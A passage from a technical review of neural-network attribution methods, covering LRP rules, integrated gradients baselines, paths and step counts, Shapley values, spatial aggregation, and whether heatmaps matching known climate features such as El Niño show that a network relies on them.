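Conservation alone doesn't single out a rule, and deep Taylor decomposition is too permissive to do so. Gibaru and Nyiri offer a newer foundation by proving that each classical rule is the unique solution to an optimisation problem in which relevance must be conserved and must divide at every unit in the same proportions as a chosen reference. For LRP-0 the reference is the set of signed contributions, and for the positive-only rule it is only the positive ones. The theorem organises the rules, but Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that it doesn't select a reference or guarantee fidelity.

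Some practical advice relies on how an explanation looks. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP that tells users "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". That is a reasonable way to design a display, but it favors explanations that seem plausible, which is especially risky in science. If climate researchers try several rules and keep the one whose heatmap best matches a known ocean pattern, the match is partly a result of their selection and can't also count as evidence that the network uses the pattern.

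The best way to justify a propagation rule is to test the specific claim that the heatmap will support on the network being explained, as in the patching experiments with RelP. Results from another architecture are a weak substitute. On VGG-16, LRP-0 had about an eighth of the positive-only rule's fidelity score. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden units take both positive and negative values, LRP-0 and a conserving version of the positive-only rule tied at 0.216, while the ordinary positive-only rule lost a median of 45% of the output.

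A paper that shows an LRP heatmap should therefore specify the rule and its parameters for every type of layer, and describe how the researchers rewrote the network beforehand. It should report both the output and the total relevance that reached the inputs, since rescaling the heatmap hides any relevance lost during propagation. It should also show the heatmap for another class or forecast quantity, and the result under at least one other defensible rule. A conclusion that holds only for $\gamma = 0.25$ may come from that choice of $\gamma$ rather than from the network.

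## How much do the baseline and path change integrated gradients?

A different baseline can change integrated gradients scores, just as a different propagation rule can change LRP scores. For the product $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and a baseline $(x'_1, x'_2)$, the formula gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{x_2 + x'_2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = (x_2 - x'_2)\,\frac{x_1 + x'_1}{2}$$

because the gradient with respect to each input is the other input, and its average along a straight line is halfway between its end values. At $(2, 3)$, three baselines give three different rankings:

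| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

All three results are complete. With the baseline (0, 0), the attributions explain why the output is 6 rather than 0, its value when both inputs are absent. With (1, 1), they explain why the output grew from 1 to 6 as both inputs rose. With (0, 3), only $x_1$ differs from the baseline, so it receives the entire attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but (0, 0) and (0, 3) both meet that condition, so the recommendation doesn't determine which one to use.

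### One temperature map, four baselines

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed how much the baseline matters in a climate problem. They used 80 simulations of 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. All share the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences, but each has its own natural fluctuations. A small network received one simulation's map of yearly temperature at 10,512 grid points and predicted the global mean for that year, averaged over all the simulations. To do this well, it had to separate the warming common to all the simulations from fluctuations such as El Niño. Its average error on new simulations was about 0.07°C.

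For one simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction against four baselines:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
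| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

They consider this dependence useful because different baselines let researchers answer different scientific questions. The Himalayas matter a great deal in explaining why 2022 was warmer than the late nineteenth century, but not in explaining why the planet is warmer than 0°C. They advise researchers to state the baseline and use the same one for every method they compare, because methods applied to different questions can otherwise appear to disagree.

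But the four maps are not equally informative about the network. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, each score is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and Mamalakis and colleagues describe their task as nearly linear. The tropics are far above 0°C, so almost any network that averages the map would give them large scores against a 0°C baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore seem too generous in taking those scores as a sign that the network has learned the role of tropical heat.

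Small scores in places that differ a lot from the baseline are better evidence. The high latitudes had warmed strongly since 1850–1880 but received almost no credit, and a strong El Niño–Southern Oscillation pattern in the tropical Pacific on the 2025 map also received little. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to discount regions with large natural variability, which an ordinary average of the map would not have done.

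### Choosing a neutral image

Mamalakis and colleagues think one uninformative baseline should be enough for a classifier, because the classes already supply the comparison. But an uninformative image is hard to find. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared several candidates on an image classifier in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020).

With a black baseline, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so its score is zero whatever the network does with it. The black parts of a killer whale therefore score zero, even if the network uses them to recognise the whale. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero, its score for a patient's predicted risk would be zero.

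Each alternative has its own drawback:

| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Every pixel moved as far as possible from its actual value | Contains a lot of information about the image |
| Blurred copy of the image | Pixels that resemble their neighbours get little credit |
| Random noise | Pixels that happen to match the noise get little credit |
| Average over many noise images or training images | Needs more samples to converge |

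The last option computes integrated gradients from many baselines and averages the scores. A black pixel can then get credit, because most of the baselines are not black there. Averaging over the three baselines for the product gives about 3.7 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. These scores are complete relative to the average output at the baselines, but they don't answer any of the three original questions. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also reports that averaging over training images often gives irrelevant background too much credit.

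Sturmfels and colleagues ran deletion tests on 1,000 images and found that no baseline was clearly best. Uniform noise and training images did well as baselines when the test removed the highest-scored pixels. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, so the result depends partly on whether the test and the explanation represent missing pixels in the same way.

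Choosing the baseline whose heatmap looks best is worse still. Sturmfels and colleagues altered pictures of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the answer. The network relied heavily on that corner. An edge detector, which uses no information about the network, outlined the digits and looked more sensible than the correct explanation.

Current weather tools also differ in their baselines. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the climatological mean of each field as its baseline, so its scores explain departures from average weather. *GeoXplain* (2026), which explains forecasts by the AI model Aurora, uses a smoothed version of the actual input. A broad warm anomaly that survives the smoothing would score highly in GNN-VIEW but hardly at all in GeoXplain. Higgs and colleagues suggest other baselines for dynamical systems, including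 a reference forecast or another member of the same ensemble.

The baseline is easiest to choose when the user already has a real comparison in mind. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains why a bank's forecast changed between two runs, so the earlier run is the obvious baseline. The user still has to choose a path between the two runs.

### The path from baseline to input

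For a path $\gamma(\alpha)$ that starts at the baseline and ends at the input, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{IG}^{\gamma}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Each gradient counts in proportion to how far $x_i$ moves at that point. For the product at $(2, 3)$, with the baseline fixed at $(0, 0)$, the path alone can reverse the result:

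| Path | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3 | 3 |
| Straight to (1, 1), then straight to (2, 3) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Change $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 6 |
| Change $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 6 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 6, so completeness is no basis for choosing between them. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input, they should get equal scores. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function. But a path that treats features symmetrically can still pass through inputs that never occur.

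A small example shows how such inputs enter the scores. Suppose that $x_2 = x_1^2$ in all real data, and that a network computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3\,(x_2 - x_1^2)^2$$

On real data the squared term and its slope are both zero. The network returns $x_1$, and its gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The points $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are both realistic, but the line between them is not. Halfway along it is $(0.5, 0.5)$, where $x_2$ should be 0.25. On that line the scores are

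$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \big[1 - 12\alpha^2(1 - \alpha)\big]\,d\alpha = 0, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 6\alpha(1 - \alpha)\,d\alpha = 1$$

Integrated gradients therefore assigns all the attribution to $x_2$, although the network responds only to $x_1$ at every real input. Integrating along the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ instead gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

A realistic path does not fully solve the problem. If the bracket were not squared, the network would still return $x_1$ on all real data, but every path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ would give scores of −2 and 3. Each gradient measures the effect of changing one input alone, and changing $x_1$ without $x_2$ moves the point off the realistic curve, even when the path stays on it.

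The problem is especially clear in genetic data, where a genotype is one of a finite set of possibilities. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) points out that a straight line passes through combinations with no support in the data. It instead builds the path from genotypes observed in the study's participants. For realistic models of the Earth system, Higgs and colleagues say nobody has yet measured how much off-manifold points distort the scores.

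### Do other paths give better scores?

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the straight line:

- **Guided paths** change the features with the smallest gradients first. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, found that this left less noise outside the object in an image. The path now depends on the network, so the straight line's guarantee of symmetry no longer applies.
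- **Manifold-based paths** use a generative model, trained on similar data, to keep the intermediate images realistic. The scores then depend on that second model too. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) notes that one method based on image diffusion does not guarantee that its path ends at the input. If it ends elsewhere, the scores add up to the wrong difference.
- **Local paths** start from references close to the input, which limits how many regions of the network they cross. They also explain less. From $(1.9, 2.9)$, the product's scores are 0.295 and 0.195, which account for a change of only 0.49 in an output of 6.

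Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured the effect of many paths on three image datasets and three classifiers. Their main measure is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. The straight, guided and manifold-based paths below all started from a black image and used 200 steps:

| Dataset and classifier | Straight line | Guided | Manifold-based |
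|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.363 | 0.359 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.471 | 0.501 |
| Pets, InceptionV3 | 0.344 | 0.359 | 0.327 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.174 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.259 | 0.308 |
| Flowers, InceptionV3 | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.253 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.251 | 0.160 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.281 | 0.235 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.303 | 0.194 |

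The guided path helped a lot on ImageNet, but it did worse than the straight line in three of the other six cases. The manifold-based path beat the straight line only twice, by less than 0.003 each time. Paths that add coarse structure before fine detail, including Kim and colleagues' own, did better on ImageNet than any path in the table.

Keeping the path realistic made hardly any difference here, but this may be partly due to the measure. Insertion and deletion tests create unrealistic images, so scores from a path that avoids such images may predict the network's behaviour on them less well. Kim and colleagues note that the mathematical criterion behind their path doesn't establish that its scores are faithful.

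Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of path from how credit is divided along it. They prove that, for a fixed path, the integral above is the only rule that meets their axioms. They then choose the path by finding the most efficient way to transport a whole distribution of reference inputs to the distribution of real data. Their path was competitive with others on deletion tests, which is a modest gain for the added complexity.

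### Too few integration steps

Even with the baseline and path fixed, the scores depend on the number of steps. For the product with a baseline of zero, taking the gradient at the end of each of $m$ equal steps gives each input a score of $3(1 + 1/m)$. With four steps, each input scores 3.75, for a total of 7.5 instead of 6. Reducing the error to 5% takes 20 steps. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step, as GeoXplain does, gives the exact answer with a single step, because the product's gradient changes at a constant rate along the line.

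Lucatelli and colleagues checked this error in a weather model similar to GraphCast. They took the 50 predictions with the largest errors, limiting how many could come from any one kind of variable. Four steps recovered a median of 96% of the difference between the forecast and the output at the baseline, but in some cases missed more than 5%. For a forecast during Hurricane Laura in 2020, four steps recovered 99.4% of the difference for temperature and 98.8% for rainfall, while 64 steps recovered 99.99% for both. The maps from 4 and 64 steps looked much alike. The tool uses four steps by default for speed, but they recommend eight for users with a graphics processor.

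Approximate scores can satisfy completeness and still be wrong, because their errors can cancel. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, the exact scores are 1 and −1. Approximating the integral with one step, using the gradient at the end of the path, gives 2 and −2. These sum to zero, as completeness requires, but each is double its exact value.

Doubling the number of steps shows the mistake, because the scores change to 1.5 and −1.5. Lucatelli and colleagues make this kind of comparison by correlating the map from $m$ steps with the map from $2m$. But correlation ignores overall size, and here it would be 1. Users should therefore compare the scores themselves as well as their pattern.

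### When integrated gradients and Shapley values agree

Shapley values average the scores from all the paths that change one feature at a time. For the product, those paths are the last two rows of the path table, and their scores average 3 for each input, the same as integrated gradients. The two methods agree for additive models and for any sum of products in which no input appears more than once in the same product, because both divide each joint effect equally among the inputs involved. Higgs and colleagues are therefore too strict when they write that the methods are guaranteed to agree only for additive models.

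They differ when an input's effect within an interaction is curved or has a kink:

| Function, baseline zero | Input | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | (2, 3) | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| $x_1^2 x_2$ | (2, 3) | 8, 4 | 6, 6 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Along the straight-line path, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so it alone determines the output and gets all the credit. In the Shapley calculation, whichever input changes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets half the credit when averaged over the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". The example is relevant to real networks because a single ReLU can produce the minimum: $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.

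Shapley values also rely on unrealistic inputs, because their intermediate inputs combine some features from the baseline with others from the actual input, such as a weather map with today's winds and the average pressure. They also take a lot of computation. For an image with 10,000 pixels, adding the pixels in just one order takes about 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients needs only one gradient calculation per step. Software therefore often uses approximations such as Deep SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for small parts of a network and combines them.

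In the temperature study, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps for each of the four baselines. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this to the simple network and the nearly linear task. Two methods with the same baseline should agree on such a network, so their agreement adds little evidence that the baseline was sensible or that the highlighted regions matter in the real climate.

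## How does spatial scale change what an explanation says?

In the temperature study, Mamalakis and colleagues calculated a score for every grid point but described the results by region. Most people also read heatmaps by region, usually by eye. Which regions stand out depends on how large an area the reader considers at once and how the reader or the software combines the scores inside it.

### Why a single grid cell means so little

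Suppose that a network measures the temperature contrast between two neighbouring cells, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$, and that the cells are at 290 and 280 kelvin. The output is 10. With three uniform baselines, integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Baseline in both cells | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 K | 290 | −280 | 10 |
| 280 K | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 290 K | 0 | 10 | 10 |

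The individual scores change completely, but their total stays the same because the network's output depends only on the temperature difference between the two cells. Warming or cooling both cells by the same amount does not change that difference.

When neighbouring cells are correlated, equally accurate networks can give them different scores. If two cells always have the same value in the training data, then $x_1$, $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ all make the same predictions on that data, and training could produce any of them. At $(1, 1)$, with a baseline of zero, the cells' scores are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1). Each pair of scores is correct for its own network. Retraining the network from a different random start could therefore change the heatmap, although the two scores would still sum to 1.

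Geoscientists have begun to study this effect, for example in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025). In *Using Grouped Features to Improve Explainable AI Results for Atmospheric AI Models*, Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2024) present a benchmark design that can measure it. They calculate outputs from a known function, train many networks on the same data as if the function were unknown, and explain every network. The spread among the explanations shows how much they depend on which network training happened to produce, and each explanation can be compared with the true attribution from the known function.

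Networks for images and maps are also designed to detect patterns. Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller (2020), in *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator*, trained a convolutional network called GREMLIN to estimate what a weather radar would show from satellite images and lightning observations. To measure how much surrounding pixels helped, they also trained versions with one-pixel filters instead of three-by-three filters. In one storm scene, a version using a single infrared channel detected 24% of the strong radar echoes with three-by-three filters and none with one-pixel filters. In tests on artificial clouds, GREMLIN predicted stronger echoes when temperature edges were sharper.

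Hilburn and colleagues applied the positive-only LRP rule to GREMLIN. They advise readers to look for overall trends in such maps, which "should not be interpreted on a pixel-by-pixel level", because LRP's rules are approximate and it was designed for classification, whereas GREMLIN estimates a quantity. Their filter experiment suggests that much of GREMLIN's evidence lies in the differences between pixels, which would be a reason not to interpret pixels individually even if the method were exact.

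### Adding up the scores in a region

Reading trends means combining scores, and the method of combining them can reverse a ranking. Suppose that region A has scores of 3, −3, 3 and −3, and region B has four scores of 1:

| How the scores are combined | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Add them with their signs | 0 | 4 |
| Add their sizes, ignoring sign | 12 | 4 |
| Add neighbouring pairs with their signs, then add the sizes of the results | 0 | 4 |

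If the network is linear and the baseline is zero, both rankings are correct. Setting all of region A to zero leaves the output unchanged, while setting all of region B to zero lowers it by 4. But setting a single cell to zero changes the output by 3 in region A and by 1 in region B.

Summing attributions with their signs preserves completeness, whereas summing their absolute values gives 16 here, a quantity the network does not compute. But a region whose signed sum is zero can still affect the output. For example, doubling the first and third cells of region A would raise the output by 6.

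The last row of the table shows why the order of operations matters. Region A disappears from the map if the software merges neighbouring cells before discarding the signs, but dominates it if the software discards the signs first. A paper that shows a smoothed heatmap of absolute scores should therefore state the block size and the order of these two steps.

### Grouping cells before explaining

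Researchers can also group the cells first and have the attribution method score whole groups. With integrated gradients this makes no difference, provided that the baseline and the straight path stay the same: moving a group's cells together gives the group exactly the sum of its cells' scores. With methods that delete or shuffle features, it can make a great difference. Take

$$f = 3\max(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) + x_5$$

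with every input equal to 1, so that the output is 4. Setting any one of the first four inputs to zero changes nothing, because the other three still supply the maximum. Setting $x_5$ to zero lowers the output by 1, so cell by cell it looks like the only input that matters. But setting the first four to zero together lowers the output by 3. Adding up their single-cell effects would not have revealed this, since four zeros make zero.

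Explanations of photographs usually group pixels into square patches or superpixels. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines superpixels as groups of pixels with similar colours and edges that very probably belong to one object, and recommends them as a way to reduce the number of features "without sacrificing soundness". That seems too generous, because superpixel boundaries depend only on the image, and the network may use a pattern that crosses them, such as the outline of an animal against grass.

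Weather data can be grouped in many more ways. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* (Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, 2023) compares three of them on FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog in South Texas 24 hours ahead. Its input is a stack of 384 maps, each 32 by 32 cells, or 393,216 numbers in total. The coarsest scheme sorted the maps into five physical themes, such as wind or surface moisture. A finer one treated each map as a feature, and the finest divided every map into blocks of cells. One method shuffles a group's values and measures how much forecasting skill the network loses. The researchers also added up the scores of small groups to see whether the totals reproduced the ranking of the larger groups.

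The explanations disagreed so much that users could reach opposite conclusions about which features influence the forecast. An earlier experiment had found that all five themes contribute to FogNet's skill. That result provides a rough check on the explanations, but only at the coarsest scale.

Krell and colleagues treat the disagreement as evidence about the size of the patterns that FogNet has learned. If single cells have little effect and blocks have a large one, FogNet probably doesn't rely on such fine detail, much as human forecasters consider the whole temperature profile rather than the temperature at one height. They therefore keep the results from different scales separate. Hajiyan (2022) had summed heatmaps from large and small superpixels, so an influence found at any scale appears in the final map, but the map doesn't show the scale at which it appeared.

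Grouped explanations can still expose faults in a model. Krell, Kamangir and Collins report in *Aggregating XAI methods for insights into geoscience models* that FogNet used maps known to be connected to fog development. But it also relied on patterns associated with the most common type of fog to predict every type.

### Patch size and object size

Experiments on photographs had already shown how much the size of a group matters. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) slid a square patch across an image and recorded how far the classifier's score fell at each position. Their test images were 224 pixels wide and showed a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank heatmaps because even the largest hid only about 15% of the ball, and the classifier still recognised it. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches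 highlighted an area bigger than the ball. Users often don't know the size of the relevant object in a real image, so they can't tell which patch size is suitable.

Bansal and colleagues found that changing the size of a 53-pixel patch by one pixel hardly altered the heatmaps, yet the standard deviation of the heatmaps' localisation scores was about 10% of the average. They also tested LIME, which removes random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model to the results. Changing the number of superpixels made its insertion scores vary about 130 times as much as changing the random seed did.

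LRP and integrated gradients have no patch size to set, but Bansal and colleagues' results still apply when these methods are checked by deleting regions. Such checks are especially difficult on satellite images because one kind of land may cover most of the scene. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) blacked out a rectangle of farmland, and the classifier's confidence that the image contained farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image black, it was still 0.38. Black is an unrealistic replacement for farmland, and the remaining fields still gave the classifier plenty of evidence.

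### Relevance per pixel

Object size also affects LRP and integrated gradients. Both methods divide a fixed total among the pixels, so a larger object gets less relevance per pixel. If two classes each have a total of 9, and one covers 900 pixels and the other 100, the averages are 0.01 and 0.09 per pixel.

In an example from Klotz and colleagues, a classifier gave farmland and urban land in the same image about equal scores, but LRP gave the farmland pixels at most 0.02 each and the urban pixels up to 0.18. On a common colour scale, the farmland would almost disappear. Rescaling each map from 0 to 1 hides the difference, but then a few extreme pixels determine how bright the others look.

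Adding up the relevance over each region gives the regional totals. Relevance per pixel is more useful for finding concentrated evidence, but it depends on the grid's resolution. If a modeller halves the width and height of every grid cell, four cells replace one, and each has on average a quarter of the original cell's relevance, even if the network uses the same weather pattern. The usual latitude–longitude grid also distorts relevance per pixel, because a cell at 60° covers half the area of a cell at the equator. Equal scores in the two cells therefore mean twice as much relevance per square kilometre at 60°.

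Some evaluation measures also favour small objects. One is sparseness, where a higher score is meant to be better. For an image almost entirely covered by forest, an occlusion heatmap that highlighted the forest evenly scored 0.08, while an LRP heatmap concentrated on one small area scored 0.47. Klotz and colleagues consider the LRP map misleading, but they judge it by where the forest is. The classifier may have relied on that small area, and only a test of the classifier could show whether it did.

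### Methods that separate scales

Another option is to make scale part of the explanation. Wavelet attribution scores wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. These coefficients record differences of a particular size at a particular place. In the simplest version, a row of four cells with values 9, 7, 3 and 1 becomes a mean of 5, a coarse difference of 3 and a fine difference of 1 in each half:

$$9 = 5+3+1, \quad 7 = 5+3-1, \quad 3 = 5-3+1, \quad 1 = 5-3-1$$

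Now compare two networks. One subtracts the right half from the left, and the other subtracts each even-numbered cell from the cell before it. Input times gradient gives these scores:

| Network | Four cells | Mean | Coarse difference | Two fine differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4$ | 9, 7, −3, −1 | 0 | 12 | 0, 0 |
| $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ | 9, −7, 3, −1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 |

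The first cell has a score of 9 in both networks. The wavelet scores have the same totals as the cell scores, 12 and 4, but they distinguish a network that responds to a broad contrast from one that responds to fine texture.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) introduced Blur Integrated Gradients, which still attributes the score to pixels but uses a path that starts from a completely blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Each stage adds detail of a certain size, so the user can record how much of the score accumulates at each scale. The method uses a Gaussian blur because, among smoothing methods that meet a few conditions of symmetry and consistency, it is the only one that never strengthens a peak or a dip as the blur increases. The path therefore shouldn't introduce features that the original image lacks.

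In Xu and colleagues' main example, most of the score for "steel arch bridge" accumulated while the width of the blur (its standard deviation) fell from 6 to 3, and most of the score for "Maltese dog" accumulated between 3 and 0. Bridges and dogs fill similar proportions of the photographs in this dataset, so object size alone doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that the network recognises bridges from coarse shapes but needs fine detail to distinguish breeds of dog.

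That conclusion depends partly on the order of the path. When the path for a product of two inputs changed them one at a time, the input that changed last got all the credit. Similarly, if a network needs both a coarse shape and fine detail, a path that adds the shape first gives the credit to the detail. If a dog's score rises late in the path, this shows that the network needed fine detail as well as the coarse shape, not that the shape was unimportant.

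Spectral Integrated Gradients, the method of Kim and colleagues, also adds coarse structure first, but it uses singular value decomposition to define it. This technique writes the difference between image and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a vertical profile $u_k$ and a horizontal profile $v_k$, with strength $\sigma_k$:

$$x - x' = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The path introduces strong patterns before weak ones, with some overlap. By default, the strongest pattern enters during the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong enters between 30% and 70%, and the weakest enters during the last 40%.

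On Kim and colleagues' main measure, insertion score minus deletion score, the spectral path beat the straight line for all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and the blur path beat it for eight. The spectral path also beat the blur path for seven of the nine, by 0.03 to 0.05 on ImageNet. These are useful gains, and the spectral method took only about 16% longer than ordinary integrated gradients. But the measure tests how well a method ranks pixels, not whether it has identified the right scale.

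Kim and colleagues acknowledge that strong patterns are usually coarse in natural images but need not be. Thin vertical stripes across a whole image form a single strong pattern because every row is the same, so they enter at the start. A broad weather front running diagonally across a map needs many patterns and enters gradually. Anyone who applies the method to weather fields should first check that the intermediate maps progress from coarse to fine.

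### Averaging maps whose features move

Averaging several heatmaps can also change the apparent scale of a feature. SmoothGrad, a popular way to clean up gradients, averages the gradient maps from many copies of the input, each with random noise added. This works well if the noise changes the strength of the scores but not their position.

Positions change too, as Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*. They studied a network that forecasts the weather over France on a grid with cells about 2.5 km wide, and calculated how the rain forecast for Paris depended on high-altitude winds. Noise that worsened the forecasts by less than 1% moved the centre of the gradient map by 10 to 15 km on average, or four to six cells. For forecasts five hours ahead, which the network makes by feeding its own output back in,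 the shift reached about 115 km. The position of a bright cell in such a map can therefore be uncertain by much more than the width of a cell.

Suppose one gradient map has a peak of 1 at cell 3 and another has a peak of 1 at cell 7. Their average has a peak of 0.5 at each cell. WassersteinGrad treats each map as a pile of sand and finds the pile that the others could become with the least movement. For these two maps, it gives a single peak at cell 5. The feature stays sharp, but cell 5 had a score of zero in both maps, so the single peak is wrong if the network uses two separate places. The method also discards the signs of the gradients before combining the maps, though one version restores the signs afterwards from the original map.

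Essafouri and colleagues report that the combined maps were about 21 times more stable than SmoothGrad's for one-hour forecasts, measured by how much the spatial pattern changes under small perturbations. The evidence for greater fidelity is weak. For five-hour forecasts, WassersteinGrad scored 0.762 on fidelity and SmoothGrad scored 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.017. The experiment also used noise that was independent in every cell, which Essafouri and colleagues admit is physically unrealistic, so some of the movement may be a response to winds that could never occur.

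Averaging noisy copies of a single weather state involves the same arithmetic as averaging heatmaps from many storms. If the network responds to the edge of each storm and the storms are in different places, the average is a broad smear. Centring every map on its storm before averaging would keep the edge sharp but blur anything fixed to the ground, such as a mountain range or a coastline.

### When different scales agree or disagree

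Agreement across scales is reassuring if the method could have given different answers. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tested whether medical classifiers had learned to use signs of a patient's sex. They ranked the regions of an image by average heatmap score and compared the classifier's ranking with that of a network trained to predict sex, controlling for the ranking of a third network trained on balanced data. For one network on chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.90 with blocks 8 pixels wide, 0.91 with blocks 16 pixels wide, 0.91 with 64 superpixels and 0.92 with 256 superpixels.

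The result doesn't depend on the choice of blocks, but part of this agreement was inevitable. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which scores positions in a network's last convolutional layer and then enlarges the result to fit the image. In ResNet50, the network used here, that layer has only 7 by 7 positions for an image 224 pixels wide, so each position covers a square 32 pixels wide. Blocks of 8 and 16 pixels only subdivide a map that was already coarse. Changing the scale can also leave errors in the attribution method uncorrected. For example, if a propagation rule gives the same heatmap for every class, merging pixels into blocks will not make the heatmaps differ.

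Cell and block scores can disagree for several reasons. High scores for cells and a low score for their block may mean that positive and negative contributions cancel, as in region A. Low scores for cells and a high score for their block may mean that the network uses a pattern, which is how Krell and colleagues would interpret it. But the function with the maximum gives the same result without using any pattern, because each cell duplicates the others. Shuffling the cells within the block can help distinguish these two cases. The maximum is the same in any order, whereas a network that responds to an edge will usually change its output when the shuffle breaks up the edge.

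## If relevance falls on known physical features, does the model rely on them?

Scientists usually compare a heatmap with physics they already know. If relevance falls on a weather front, a vortex or the warm water of an El Niño, they have found correspondence, a statistical match between where relevance falls and where a known feature lies. Many conclude from this match that the network has learned the physics. The network may well rely on the feature, but several other things can produce the same match.

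### El Niño and the usual inference

Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2019) made this argument in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, when they introduced LRP to geoscience. They trained a small network on global maps of sea surface temperature anomalies to distinguish El Niño months, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm, from La Niña months, when it is unusually cool. The network classified all 168 test months correctly. In the average LRP heatmap for El Niño, most of the relevance fell on the tropical Pacific. The relevance also moved with the warm water, which lay in the central Pacific in a 1987 event and in the eastern Pacific in a 1998 one. Toms and colleagues concluded that the network "learns the physical structures of the various modes of ENSO" (the El Niño–Southern Oscillation). They proposed that such an interpretation, rather than the network's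 predictions, could be the scientific result.

The right answer is partly known in this example because Toms and colleagues labelled each month with an index that averages the anomalies over one box in the Pacific, from 170°W to 120°W and within 5° of the equator. An accurate network has to use that box, or water that warms and cools along with it, so relevance in the tropical Pacific is expected. But a network could get the labels right by averaging the box, without distinguishing between types of El Niño. Toms and colleagues followed relevance over time at two locations, and one of them, at 110°W, is outside the box, so the heatmaps also assign relevance to water that isn't used to compute the label.

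The index is a linear function of the temperatures, so a linear model that averaged the box should get nearly every month right. The paper's linear method got only 81.5% right. It compared each month with a global map of regression coefficients, which was evidently a poor classifier, so the paper was wrong to take the low score as a sign that the network's nonlinearity was important.

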